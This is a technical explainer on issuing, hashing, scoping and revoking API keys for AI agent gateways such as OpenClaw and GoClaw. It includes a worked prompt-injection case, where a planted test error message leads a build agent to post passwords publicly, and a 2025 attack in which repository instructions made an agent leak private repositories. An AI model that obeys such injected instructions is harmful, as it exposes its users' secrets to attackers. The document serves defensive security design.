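# Scoped, Expiring and Revocable API Keys for AI Agents

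## What an agent gateway is and what a key does there

An agent gateway is a server that people and programs use to direct AI agents, and that the agents use to reach their tools. An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools and has some freedom to choose which. It reads a request, runs a tool such as a file search or a shell command, reads the result and picks the next step. A client is any program that calls the gateway, such as a dashboard, a command-line tool, a build system or another agent. OpenClaw is an open-source agent gateway. GoClaw is a port of OpenClaw to the programming language Go that supports many separate customers on one server.

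Both gateways admit callers by key. A key is a secret string that the caller sends, and the gateway uses it to decide whether to admit the caller and what to let the caller do. The stakes are higher than at most web services because an admitted caller can give tasks to an agent that may have access to a mailbox, a code repository and a command line.

### One request from end to end

Suppose a software project's nightly build fails. The build system calls an agent to find the cause and file a report on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. This process involves keys at five points.

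1. The build system connects to the gateway and presents its key. Under OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*, the first message on a new connection must be a `connect` request, which carries the client's token and a list of the scopes it wants. (A scope is a named permission, such as the right to read.) The gateway answers with the scopes it has actually granted.

2. The build system sends its message to the agent, and the gateway checks whether the client's scopes cover that type of request. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes this check as "only the first gate", since a small request can contain a bigger one. An ordinary chat message needs the write scope. A chat message that consists of the command `/config set` changes the gateway's own settings, and for that OpenClaw demands the admin scope as well.

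3. The gateway passes the message to a language model. If the model runs at an outside company, that company checks a key too, normally the gateway operator's account key, which the build system never sees.

4. The model reads the build log and asks for a tool. It can only write out the call; the software around it carries the call out. If the tool sits on a separate server, the two sides may well use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and the gateway is now a client itself. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), it sends an access token with every HTTP request, and the tool server must verify that the issuer meant the token for that server.

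5. The tool server calls GitHub, and GitHub checks the token that comes with the call. GitHub has no record of the build system, its key or its scopes.

Some installations lack the fourth check. MCP makes authorization optional, and a tool server that runs as a local process normally takes its credentials from its environment (the settings it receives at startup) rather than through a token exchange.

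That is a pity, because the fourth point may matter most. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should decide on authorization at each tool call rather than rely on broad trust granted at the start. When the build system presented its key, nobody yet knew what the agent would try to do. The request was to find a cause, and nobody could judge whether that covered reading a particular file or posting a particular paragraph in public until the model wrote out the call.

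### Inbound and outbound keys

Agent gateways involve two kinds of keys. Inbound keys give clients access to the gateway. Outbound keys give the agent, or the gateway and tools that work for it, access to other services.

The two sets of credentials must be kept separate. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server that calls another service to use a separate token from that service's own issuer, and forbids it from passing on the token it received from its client. If servers passed tokens along, each service would have to accept tokens meant for other services, and a malicious server could use a client's token elsewhere.

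Because the two sets of keys are separate, the scopes on an inbound key don't limit the outbound ones. The build system's key includes no GitHub permissions, but if the agent's GitHub token can delete repositories, anyone allowed to send the agent messages has some chance of getting a repository deleted unless another check prevents it. Revoking the build system's key doesn't affect the GitHub token either. An operator therefore has to limit both sets, and OpenClaw has separate settings for this. By default, an agent that works in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running commands) gets no GitHub token, and an administrator has to turn on that access for each agent.

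The last hop, from a tool server to a service such as Salesforce or GitHub, has also had the least developed standards. South (2025) noted in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, that MCP had not fully standardized how the server identifies itself to the service, and that developers often built their own methods.

### What a key proves and what it permits

Most of these keys are bearer keys. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token for the web as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without needing a further secret. A copy therefore works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the copying because the original is still in place. For this reason, Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses, which servers are very likely to log, and MCP forbids it.

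A gateway can require more than possession of a token. When an OpenClaw client connects, the gateway sends it a one-time value, and the client replies with a signature from its device's private key. A thief who copied only the token could not produce that signature. However, trusted programs on the gateway's own machine may omit the signature if they present the gateway's shared token.

Authentication identifies the caller, which must happen before authorization can decide whether that caller may do what it asks. Web servers use a separate error code for each kind of failure. Under Jones and Hardt's standard, a server returns 401 for a token that is expired, revoked or malformed, and 403 for a valid token whose scopes are insufficient. A client that receives a 401 should get a new token, but after a 403 a new token with the same scopes will also fail. Gateways do not always follow this distinction.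 GoClaw's documentation lists 401 as the response to a caller who tries to manage keys without the admin role, even though that caller may hold a valid key.

Most of what a gateway has to authorize falls under four rights. Read is the right to see state, such as sessions and logs. Execute is the right to make agents act, for instance by sending them messages, and both OpenClaw and GoClaw call it "write". Approve is the right to decide whether actions the gateway has held back may proceed. Admin is the right to change settings, keys and permissions. Both gateways also have narrower scopes, such as one for pairing new devices.

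### Where the permissions live

A server that receives a token has to find out from its own records or from the token itself what the token permits.

An API key is usually a random string with no meaning of its own. GoClaw's keys consist of the prefix `goclaw_` followed by 32 random hexadecimal digits. The gateway's database has a row for each key that records its name, scopes, expiry and whether an administrator has revoked it. The row stores a hash (a one-way fingerprint) of the key instead of the key itself. The gateway looks up what the key allows in this row, so an administrator can shut off a key by changing the row, without touching the client.

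A signed token, commonly a JSON Web Token (JWT), carries its own permissions. The issuer signs a set of claims, typically the holder's identity, its scopes, the server the token is for and the expiry time. The receiving server verifies the signature instead of looking up the token in a database on every request. However, the server will keep accepting a token the issuer has withdrawn until it expires, unless the server also checks a list of withdrawn tokens or asks the issuer.

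OAuth is the standard behind the buttons that let one application use a person's account at another. Unlike an ordinary API key, an OAuth access token comes from an authorization server, usually after the account's owner has agreed. The Agentic AI Foundation says that in MCP, the authorization server determines who the client is and what access someone granted it, and the tool server then validates the token, checks that it was issued for that server, and applies the token's scopes along with the server's own policy.

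Jones and Hardt allow an OAuth token either to refer to a record or to contain the data itself under a signature. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* defines a shared format for signed tokens. OAuth is a procedure for issuing tokens, which can be written as JWTs, although developers sometimes treat the two as rival options.

A single product may well use all of these. The *API keys* documentation for misp-workbench, a threat-intelligence application, recommends OAuth tokens for people at a browser and looked-up API keys for long-running scripts, and says that MCP clients get a signed JWT.

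### From one shared secret to many keys

The simplest gateway has one secret token, which the operator writes into the configuration file and copies to every client. This works for one person with one laptop, but causes problems with ten clients. A dashboard that only displays information has the same access as the owner. To shut out one client, the operator has to replace the token on the other nine. The token also doesn't identify which client sent a request.

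GoClaw moved away from this arrangement in March 2026, when its developers added keys that an administrator can create, limit and revoke individually. GoClaw's *API Keys & RBAC* (role-based access control) includes a sample key for a build system, which has the read and write scopes and expires after 30 days, and one for a dashboard, which has only the read scope. Someone who steals the dashboard key may still do harm with what they can read, but they cannot start an agent.

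GoClaw still accepts the old shared token, which admits its holder as a "super-admin" with no scope restrictions. If the operator has set no token, GoClaw treats every caller as an administrator, including callers with no key. OpenClaw has a similar weakness on several of its HTTP interfaces, where a caller with the shared token receives the full default set of scopes even if it asks for fewer. An operator who issues carefully scoped keys but leaves the shared token in old configuration files has gained very little.

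The principle behind the change is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They called this least privilege and saw it mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. The idea comes partly from a 1966 operating system design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who introduced the word "capability". *Early Capability Architectures* explains that each running program in that design had a list of capabilities. Each capability named one object and the actions the program could perform on it, and a program that started a subordinate program could give it only capabilities from its own list. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as "an unforgeable ticket", and a scoped API key is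 a weaker descendant of it. On the first computer to run the MIT scheme, the operating system kept the list in memory that programs could neither inspect nor alter. An API key is a piece of text that any program holding it can print, log or send to a stranger, and agents work by reading and writing text.

### Theft, injection and plain error

A key can lead to harm in three ways, and a good defence against one may do nothing to prevent another.

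The first is theft, where somebody finds the build system's key in a log file and calls the gateway from another machine. The requests look legitimate to the server, a problem the Model Context Protocol warns about for stolen tokens in general. Anything that shortens the key's life or limits what it can access will help, and a device signature may stop the thief altogether. An attacker who takes over the client itself can use its key in much the same way, and may also get the device's private key.

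Prompt injection is text, placed in material that an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker does not need to steal a key. Suppose an outsider contributes a test whose error message tells the agent to copy the project's passwords into a public report. The build fails overnight, and the agent reads the log and obeys. All five checks pass, because the build system is genuine, its scopes cover the request, and the GitHub token permits posting reports. An agent that serves an attacker's purpose while holding its legitimate keys is called a compromised agent.

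Surapani and colleagues class this as a way to bypass authorization, and as a variant of the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority for someone who has no right to it. They trace the problem to the dual role of tools. An agent needs permission to read an inbox, for example, but strangers can also leave instructions there. Expiry is a poor defence here because an agent following injected instructions may need only a few seconds to do harm, whereas a thief who finds a one-hour key in last month's backup can't use it. The damage depends far more on what the agent's keys allow.

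An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking. For example, a developer asks it to clear out stale branches, and it deletes a release branch that it mistakes for a stale one. Defences against stolen keys and hostile text don't prevent this. One reason agents are prone to such mistakes, according to South, is that they have to infer from loose instructions, and perhaps from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, how much authority the user meant to give them, whereas clicking a button in ordinary software shows the user's intent clearly. A scope that withholds the power to delete helps here, as does a required approval if the approver reads the branch name.

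## Generating a key and storing only its hash

The build system needs a key before it can call the gateway. In GoClaw, an administrator creates one with a single request containing a name, at least one scope and, optionally, a lifetime in seconds. The gateway then takes five steps.

1. It draws 16 random bytes, or 128 bits.
2. It writes them as 32 hexadecimal characters, which carry four bits each, and puts `goclaw_` in front.
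3. It computes the key's hash with SHA-256, a standard one-way function that turns an input of any length into 256 bits.
4. It saves the hash and the first eight random characters in the key's database row.
5. It sends the full key back to the administrator and keeps no copy.

The sample key in GoClaw's documentation has 42 hexadecimal characters after the prefix instead of the 32 described above. Somebody probably typed it by hand, since the sample record further down the page also has an error, showing that the key was last used five minutes before it was created. A validation rule that requires the sample's length would reject every real key.

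The random bytes must come from the operating system's secure generator. An ordinary random-number function may take its starting value from the clock, which makes its output much easier to guess. If that value is the time in milliseconds, an attacker who knows the day the key was created has only 86.4 million values to try. The key's row stores the creation time to the second, so an attacker who can read the row has only 1,000 to try.

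A token's length can also overstate its randomness. In *Requirement on token lengths may less than core OAuth requires*, Heenan objected to a draft rule for financial services that set a minimum of 128 bits without saying whether it meant length or randomness. A 128-bit token made of plain text characters holds less than 112 bits of randomness.

GoClaw shows the key only once because it does not keep the key itself. Anyone who loses a key has to revoke it and create another. HeroUI, whose service lets developers put agents into their applications, allows users to copy active keys again later. This is convenient, but it requires the service to store keys in a recoverable form, and an intruder may be able to recover them too.

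Displaying a key only once can still expose it. AgentX's *Scoped API tokens* describes a command that prints a new token in the terminal. If an agent runs that command, the token enters the agent's context (the text the model works from) and quite possibly a saved transcript.

### The record and the lookup

In PostgreSQL, a common database, a table for such keys could look like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE api_keys (
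  id             uuid PRIMARY KEY,
  key_hash       bytea NOT NULL UNIQUE,  -- SHA-256 of the whole key
  display_prefix text NOT NULL,          -- e.g. goclaw_a1b2c3d4
  name           text NOT NULL,
  owner_id       uuid NOT NULL,
  scopes         text[] NOT NULL,
  created_at     timestamptz NOT NULL,
  expires_at     timestamptz,            -- empty: never expires
  last_used_at   timestamptz,
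  revoked_at     timestamptz             -- empty: still active
);
```

It's easy to leave the owner out of a key's record, but two years later it is hard to find out who asked for a key named `ci-pipeline`. Hoop, an access gateway whose keys also serve AI agents, records who created each key and who deactivated it. The date of last use helps identify keys to remove. Paddle, a payments company, added this date to its keys in 2025 so that customers could find inactive ones and notice suspicious activity.

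Developers tend to give empty fields the most permissive meaning. In GoClaw, a request without a lifetime produces a key that never expires. In *symbi-runtime 1.9.0*, software for running agents, a key record without a list of agents gives access to all of them. It would be safer to make the administrator choose "never" or "all" explicitly.

When a request arrives, the gateway checks the key as follows.

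1. Read the key from the request's `Authorization` header. If there is none, refuse.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the whole string.
3. Find the row with that hash. If there is none, refuse.
4. If `revoked_at` has a value, refuse.
5. If `expires_at` has a value and that moment has passed, refuse.
6. Load the scopes and the owner, attach them to the request and update `last_used_at`.

The server should return the same 401 response whenever it refuses a key, so that a stranger who finds an old key can't learn whether it was ever real. The database indexes the hashes, so looking up a key takes about as long with a million keys as with ten. Many gateways cache the result of the lookup, which can delay revocation.

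RESTHeart, a server that gives programs web access to a database, performs the expiry test even though the database deletes expired rows automatically. The deletion runs late, so an expired key can still be in the table.

### Why a fast hash is enough

IETF's *Password Storage* (2026), a draft standard, forbids servers to store passwords with functions "designed for speed such as SHA256". The rule makes sense for passwords, but the reason for it doesn't apply to long random keys.

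A thief who has copied a table of hashes can't reverse them, but can guess an input, hash it and look for a match. At 10^12 guesses a second, the thief could try all 26^8 strings of eight lowercase letters, about 2 × 10^11, in 0.2 seconds. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. At the same rate, the thief would take about 5 × 10^18 years to try half of them, the average needed to find the right one. That is about 400 million times the age of the universe.

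Passwords also need a salt, a random value that the server stores with each hash and mixes into the input. Without it, two people with the same password have the same hash, and a thief can test each guess against the whole table at once. Random keys don't need a salt because they are almost never the same and are too hard to guess. Even testing each guess against a table of 1.5 million keys, a thief would need about 7 trillion years to find the first match.

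All this assumes that the server generated the key. If operators can choose their own key, as they often can with the older shared tokens, some will pick a memorable phrase. The gateway should then treat the key as a password.

### Eight characters on display

GoClaw's list of keys shows the first eight random characters of each key so that an administrator can tell the keys apart. Anyone who copies the database gets these characters along with the hash. Eight hexadecimal characters carry 32 bits, which leaves 96 bits secret.

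*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, covers people who log in rather than programs, but it has a rule for similar secrets, called look-up secrets. These are random codes that a service hands out in advance, such as recovery codes for a lost phone. The service may store a code with at least 112 bits of strength under an ordinary approved hash, but a weaker code needs a salt and a slow password hash. GoClaw's full key has 128 bits, but only 96 of them remain secret, which is below the 112-bit threshold.

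The shortfall has little practical effect. At 10^12 guesses a second, finding a key with 96 bits of randomness takes 1.3 billion years on average. Guessing a billion times faster would cut that to about fifteen months, but that is roughly the pace of the entire Bitcoin network in 2025, and nobody will spend that much on a build system's key. At the same pace, 112 bits would take 82,000 years.

Other standards set different minimums. NIST requires only 64 bits for session secrets, which keep a person logged in. In the passage that Heenan quotes, OAuth's core standard requires an attacker's chance of guessing a token to be at most 2^-128 and recommends at most 2^-160. A GoClaw key would exactly meet the requirement, but would fail it once somebody had seen the eight characters.

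Showing four characters instead of eight would fix this by leaving exactly 112 bits, and Hoop's preview shows only four. A longer key would also work. Keys in misp-workbench have 40 hexadecimal characters, or 160 bits, so it could show eight characters and still have 128 bits left. The Go library authcore avoids the problem by making each key from a short tag, a public identifier and a 256-bit secret, so an administrator can recognise a key by its identifier without seeing any of the secret.

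### SHA-256, HMAC and scrypt

Agent gateways commonly use plain SHA-256. GoClaw does, and so does *agentkey* (2026), a component of another gateway. But some developers prefer a slow hash even for random keys. Inkeep's *API Key Management*, which covers a framework for building agents, specifies scrypt, a deliberately slow password hash that uses a lot of memory.

The gateway also has to run the slow hash each time it checks a key. A person logs in once and then works for hours, but a program sends its key with every request, so RESTHeart rejects bcrypt, another slow hash. If one check takes 50 milliseconds, a processor core can admit 20 requests a second and has no time left for anything else. SHA-256 needs less than a microsecond for a short key. With common settings, scrypt also uses 16 megabytes of memory per check, so a hundred simultaneous requests need 1.6 gigabytes. A cache reduces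 this work for keys the gateway has seen recently, but not for junk that an attacker sends to keep it busy. *API Keys Simplified*, a Rust library, therefore puts a checksum in each key and tests it before running the slow hash. This stops random junk, but an attacker who can compute the checksum can get past it.

A salted hash also complicates the lookup. The same key gives a different hash under each salt, so the gateway can't search the table for the hash and needs another way to find the row. *symbi-runtime 1.9.0*, which uses the slow hash Argon2, puts an identifier and a dot before the secret. Inkeep's key record has a public identifier that could serve the same purpose. Openstatus, a monitoring service, generates 16 random bytes and keeps eight visible characters like GoClaw, but it hashes with bcrypt and uses the visible characters for the lookup. With about 77,000 keys, there is an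 even chance that two share those characters, in which case the server has to run the slow hash on each candidate.

Suppose scrypt cuts a thief's speed from 10^12 guesses a second to 10^5. That factor of ten million is equivalent to about 23 extra random bits. Six more hexadecimal characters would add 24 bits without slowing each request. For a key that the server generates, a longer key is therefore a better choice than scrypt.

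HMAC, a keyed hash, mixes a secret into every hash, and the server keeps that secret outside the database. A thief who has only the table can't test guesses, even for a weak key. authcore stores its keys this way, and NIST recommends a similar extra step for passwords, preferably with the secret in protected hardware. The same API key always gives the same hash, so the gateway can still use it to find the row.

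The drawback is that the operator has one more secret to protect. If the operator loses it, every key stops working at once. To change the secret, the gateway has to keep the old one for a while and rehash each key when its client next presents it, because the gateway has the full key only then.

| | SHA-256 | HMAC-SHA256 | scrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one check | under a microsecond | about a microsecond | milliseconds, plus megabytes of memory |
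| Can the gateway find the row by the hash? | Yes | Yes | No, it needs an identifier |
| What can a thief do with the table alone? | Test guesses fast | Nothing without the server's secret | Test guesses slowly |
| Does the server need a secret? | No | Yes | No |

Comparing keys can leak information through timing. An ordinary comparison stops at the first wrong character, so it takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right. If a gateway compared raw keys this way, an attacker with precise enough measurements could work out a GoClaw key one character at a time. With 16 candidates for each of 32 positions, the attack would need at most 512 distinct guesses, each repeated many times to average out network noise.

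Hashing a submitted key before comparing it removes most of the danger of a timing attack. Changing one character of a guess changes the whole hash unpredictably, so an attacker might at best learn part of the stored hash and would still have to reverse it. better-openclaw, a separate project built around OpenClaw, also compares the hashes with a function that takes the same time wherever they differ. This adds practically no overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out.

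### Prefixes and checksums

Keys often leak through carelessness. The security company GitGuardian counted more than 28 million leaked secrets in one year's additions to public GitHub repositories, according to *Securing non-human identities*, in which Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley announced a new key format at Cloudflare. Scanners can catch such leaks early, but only if they can tell a key from any other string of letters and digits.

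Many of GitHub's tokens used to be 40 hexadecimal characters, which made them look exactly like the hashes common in code repositories. In 2021 GitHub gave each type of token a prefix, such as `ghp_` for a person's token and `ghs_` for one that an installed app uses. It expected the prefix alone to reduce the false alarm rate in scans for leaked tokens to 0.5 percent. Each token has 30 random characters after the prefix, then a six-character checksum. The token is still 40 characters long, but its random part carries 178 bits of randomness instead of 160 because it draws on 62 different characters instead of 16.

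A checksum is a short value that anyone can compute from the rest of the key. To test a suspected `ghp_` token, *keyhog-scanner 0.5.39* runs the 30 random characters through the standard CRC32 function and compares the result with the last six. A random string of letters and digits passes about once in 57 billion attempts. The scanner doesn't have to contact GitHub or know any secret. But because anyone can compute the checksum, a correct one doesn't prove that GitHub issued the token, and a gateway still has to look the key up.

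Cloudflare's newer keys follow the same pattern, with a prefix, 40 characters and a checksum. The prefix is `cfk_` for the old all-access type of key, `cfut_` for a user's token and `cfat_` for an account's token. Hutchings and colleagues explain that GitHub scans every commit for these formats, tests the checksum and notifies Cloudflare, which automatically revokes any token found in a public repository.

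Agent gateways have been less thorough. GoClaw's keys have a prefix, but the documented format includes no checksum. A misp-workbench key still looks like GitHub's old tokens, to stay compatible with MISP, the older threat-sharing software. Scanners can't detect even a good prefix until someone adds it to their rules.

Those rules also need updating. GitHub (2026) announced in April that tokens for installed apps would grow to about 520 characters. They still start with `ghs_`, now followed by the app's ID and a signed JWT. The old search pattern, which allows exactly 36 letters and digits after the prefix, may not match them. In May GitHub recommended a pattern that accepts 36 or more characters, including dots, hyphens and underscores. An agent gateway that uses the old pattern to remove secrets from tool output could let the new tokens through to the model.

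### A copied database and everything else

Hashing protects keys only against somebody reading the table where the gateway stores them, perhaps through a stolen backup, a software flaw or a curious employee. *OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt et al., 2013) lists the theft of access tokens from a server's database as a threat.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a misconfigured database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that exposed 1.5 million API tokens to outsiders. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* explains that anyone with those tokens could impersonate any agent on the platform. If Moltbook had stored only the hashes of long random tokens, nobody could have used a copy of the table to log in as an agent.

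Hashing would not have solved the whole problem, because Wiz found that outsiders could also write to the database. An attacker with that access can invent a key, compute its SHA-256 hash and put the hash into another agent's row. HMAC prevents this, since the attacker doesn't have the server's secret. But protecting the key table doesn't stop an attacker from changing other tables directly. Neowin reports that the researchers could still alter posts after a first repair. The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI keys in plain text, and hashing Moltbook's own tokens would not have protected those keys.

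The client still needs a readable copy of its key, and often keeps it on disk. Hoop's command-line tool writes the key to a configuration file in the user's home directory, where an agent that can read the user's files may find it. According to the better-openclaw documentation, raw keys are never written to disk, but operators are also supposed to list them in a settings file called `.env`.

Keys also get into logs, for example through AgentX, which accepts a token in the URL when a browser can't send it in a header. The gateway briefly handles every key in readable form when a request arrives, so an intruder who controls the gateway can collect keys as requests arrive.

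The agent's context is the newest place where keys can leak. Once a key is there, the model can repeat it in an answer, a tool call or a file. Recognisable key formats help here too. Hutchings and colleagues describe a Cloudflare service that scans prompts and model responses for the company's tokens and can block them.

### Outbound keys need encryption

The gateway has to encrypt an outbound key rather than store only its hash, because it needs to recover the original. When the agent reports the failed build, the gateway decrypts the GitHub token with a secret encryption key and sends it to GitHub.

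For this reason, GoClaw hashes the keys of its own clients but encrypts its keys for model providers with AES-256-GCM. AES-256 is a standard cipher with a 256-bit key, and the GCM mode also detects changes to the encrypted text. GoClaw stores credentials for command-line tools, including GitHub's, in the same way, and passes them to the tool's process rather than to the model. With GCM, the software must use a fresh value, called a nonce, for every encryption under the same key. Reusing a nonce can expose the encrypted contents and let an attacker forge new encrypted text.

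The encryption key must not be stored in the same database or backup as the data it encrypts, or anyone who steals a copy can decrypt it. A separate secrets service or protected hardware is better. But the gateway must be able to decrypt the data at any moment, so an intruder who takes over the running gateway can decrypt it too.

If the encryption key leaks, the operator has to replace every outbound key at GitHub, the model provider and every other service. Encrypting everything again under a new key is not enough, because a thief with an old backup can still decrypt it with the leaked key.

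## Read, execute and admin scopes

After the gateway finds a key's row, it compares the row's scopes with the method the client is calling. A method is a single named operation, such as `chat.send`. OpenClaw now has ten scopes, three of which correspond to the rights to read, execute and administer.

| Right | Scope | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `operator.read` | Status, lists, logs, conversation histories, audit records |
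| Execute | `operator.write` | Sending messages to agents, calling tools directly, relaying commands to paired devices |
| Admin | `operator.admin` | Changing settings, installing updates, assigning roles to people, removing projects |

The admin scope differs from read and execute because its holder can change what everyone else may do. In GoClaw, an admin key can create other keys, so someone who steals one for a minute can create a second admin key that never expires. Revoking the stolen key does not revoke the second. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) notes that Amazon's cloud classifies "Permissions management" separately from ordinary writes.

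Scope names are not standard across gateways. AgentX's `dashboard:write` scope covers agents, schedules and the raw configuration. A developer who knows OpenClaw's "write" scope could easily grant admin rights by mistake.

### Which scopes include which

OpenClaw's main rules of implication fit in four lines (without the `operator.` prefix):

```text
admin           includes every other scope
write           includes read, sessions.write and talk
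read            includes sessions.read
sessions.write  includes sessions.read
```

The session scopes are for people who only need conversations. `sessions.read` lets the holder see conversations visible to them, but not the gateway's logs and diagnostics. `sessions.write` also lets them start and continue their own conversations. `talk` covers voice sessions. Write access does not include the scopes for approvals, pairing, secrets in the voice configuration, or questions agents ask people. A client that may start an agent therefore can't approve the agent's held actions unless someone also grants it the approvals scope.

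A gateway has to be programmed to treat admin scope as including write. If it only looks for the string `operator.write` in a key's list of scopes, it will reject an admin key. This happened to OpenClaw in February 2026, when a new version sent some older devices into an endless loop of requests for more access because they held admin tokens and the gateway required write. OpenClaw's *Gateway*, a record of the code change, describes the fix, which made admin satisfy write.

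A gateway also needs a rule for scopes that don't exist yet. If a later version of OpenClaw adds `operator.billing`, only admin keys and keys that list that exact scope will have it. This is the right default for write keys, because they don't gain access when new scopes are added. But an admin key issued last year may give access to methods that didn't exist when it was issued.

GoClaw rejects any scope outside its list of five when a key is created. A mistyped scope therefore causes an error immediately, instead of producing a key that fails later for no obvious reason.

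### Execute reaches every tool the agent holds

Execute sits in the middle of the order, but because a key's scopes don't limit the agent's outbound credentials, its reach is often close to admin's. Let *D* be the set of actions that the key opens directly, and let *T(a)* be everything that agent *a* can do with its tools and their credentials. For a key that can message agents *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the effective permissions are

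*D* ∪ *T*(*a*₁) ∪ … ∪ *T*(*a*ₙ)

together with the tools of any further agents that these agents can message. A key whose only direct permission is `chat.send` has a tiny *D* and may still be able to empty a mailbox. The model might refuse the request, of course. But the caller can reword it and try again, so nobody should count a refusal as an access control.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes the same union in prompt injection, where an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. The holder of an execute key starts with those capabilities and doesn't need to inject anything.

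The union can also grow without anyone editing the key. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that the official GitHub tool server offered over 90 tools, and that almost all applications connecting to such servers enable new tools as soon as they are offered. If an update adds a tool for deleting repositories, any agent connected through such an application can use it, and so can every client with execute scope on that agent. *MCP-38* adds that servers request more permissions as they gain features but keep them all when features are removed.

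A tool server often can't tell who is making a call. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) sorts MCP servers by how they authorize callers. Some check nothing. Many authorize once and reuse the stored result for later calls, and a smaller number require authorization again when a new agent or caller appears. If a server reuses a stored authorization, an administrator might log the mail tool in on Monday, and a build system's request could go through on the same login on Tuesday.

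OpenClaw's write scope also permits direct tool calls, which don't go through a model that might refuse them. GoClaw lets any caller with the execute scope create scheduled jobs, so an operator who revokes such a key should check for jobs created with it.

Execute access has sometimes allowed admin changes. OSV's *OpenClaw*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a case from March 2026. The OpenClaw software blocked a write-scoped client from editing the settings directly, but the same client could send a chat command that changed the list of people allowed to contact the agents. The developers had added an admin check to two similar commands but missed this one.

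The most effective way to limit what an execute key can do is usually to remove tools from the agent or restrict the key to an agent with few tools.

### What a read key can see

A read key can't start anything, but it can be used to read an agent's transcripts. These contain whatever the agent's tools returned, which may include customer records, source code or a password from a configuration file. OpenClaw warns that anyone whose role lets them view other people's conversations can see complete shared transcripts from every agent, including tool output.

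Read access to logs carries the same risk. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes a March 2025 attack on a popular component for GitHub Actions, the service that builds and tests projects on GitHub. The attacker altered the component to search the build process's memory for credentials and print them in the build log. The attack exposed an estimated 23,000 repositories. Anyone who could read one of those logs could copy working keys from it, and a copied key may well carry execute or admin rights elsewhere.

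Some information is sensitive even though it contains no secret. Moazen and colleagues rate most read permissions on a public GitHub repository as low risk, but give a medium rating to the one for vulnerability alerts, which list flaws the project hasn't fixed.

OpenClaw has separated one kind of secret from its general read scope. A client with read can fetch the voice configuration, but it also needs `operator.talk.secrets` or admin to include the secrets. This seems a good pattern for any method that returns both harmless settings and credentials.

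OpenClaw's read scope is not meant to keep one person's data private from another. Any client with `operator.read` can retrieve the records of which identity each agent run used, with secrets removed, and the documentation describes the scope as "not a per-person or hostile multi-tenant privacy boundary". Teams that must not see each other's data need separate gateways. A role can hide other people's conversations, and OpenClaw then also withholds the gateway's total cost, since it could include the cost of hidden conversations.

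Read-only access also has exceptions. An OpenClaw user with the read scope can change their own display name and connect their own GitHub account. Both changes affect only that user, but an auditor who takes the scope's name literally would miss them.

Gateways also push messages to clients without a request. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, filters these messages by scope, so notices about pending approvals go only to clients that hold the approvals scope. A gateway that checks scopes only on incoming requests would leak these notices to every connected dashboard.

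### Scopes folded into roles

GoClaw has five scopes, but it doesn't check them against methods one by one. It converts a key's scopes into one of three roles and then checks the role:

1. If the key has the admin scope, its role is admin.
2. Otherwise, if it has write, approvals or pairing, its role is operator.
3. Otherwise, its role is viewer.

An operator can use every method that requires the operator role, which in GoClaw's documentation as of April 2026 included sending chats, deleting sessions and creating scheduled jobs. If a company puts a key with only the approvals scope on an on-call engineer's phone, that key can therefore start agents. Worse, it can also approve those agents' requests.

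A GoClaw key with only the pairing scope can delete a conversation but can't use `pairing.approve` to approve a pairing, because only admins can call that method.

This follows from using a ladder, where each role includes the powers of every role below it. In OpenClaw, neither write nor approvals includes the other. A ladder would have to put them on the same rung, which gives each the other's powers, or on different rungs, which gives the higher one the lower one's powers. Renaming the roles doesn't help. Three roles also allow few distinctions in a large system, and GoClaw's *REST API* counts about 308 web endpoints.

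A ladder of roles can still be reasonable. NAAS's *Role-Based Access Control*, a design record for a service that runs commands on its callers' behalf, chose viewer, operator and admin because the order is easy to understand and needs no table of permissions. It acknowledges the drawback that an administrator can only let a viewer send commands by promoting them to operator, which also lets them cancel and replay jobs. That may be fine for a small team. GoClaw's version is misleading, though, because the administrator picks from five scopes but gets only three roles, so the gateway's control over access is less precise than the form suggests.

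PraisonAI has the same five scopes and keeps them separate. Sending a chat message requires the `write` scope, and resolving an approval requires `approvals`. If a request fails because it lacks a scope, the error message includes the missing scope, so the operator can add only that one. But if the operator hasn't set a scope policy, every authenticated client receives all five.

Roles are safer when they can only remove permissions. In OpenClaw, a person's role can limit the scopes a connection already has but can't add new ones.

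### Which agent, which repository

A complete permission pairs an operation with a resource, such as "send messages" with "the support agent", because the right to execute doesn't specify which agents the client may use. Restricting the resource shrinks the union above, since a key that can message only one agent gives access only to that agent's tools and those of any agents it can call.

A classic GitHub personal token with the `repo` scope works on every repository its owner can access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa consider a coding assistant with such a token, connected through GitHub's own tool server as of August 2026. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. If the owner can access 50 repositories, there are up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. The assistant needs two of them to summarise the open issues of one repository.

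In an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025, instructions planted in a public repository led an agent with excess access to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. GitHub lets users restrict a fine-grained token to chosen repositories and permissions, and a token limited to reading the public repository would have stopped this attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. Parkinson and colleagues consider the central dilemma to be that useful agents need authority that changes from task to task.

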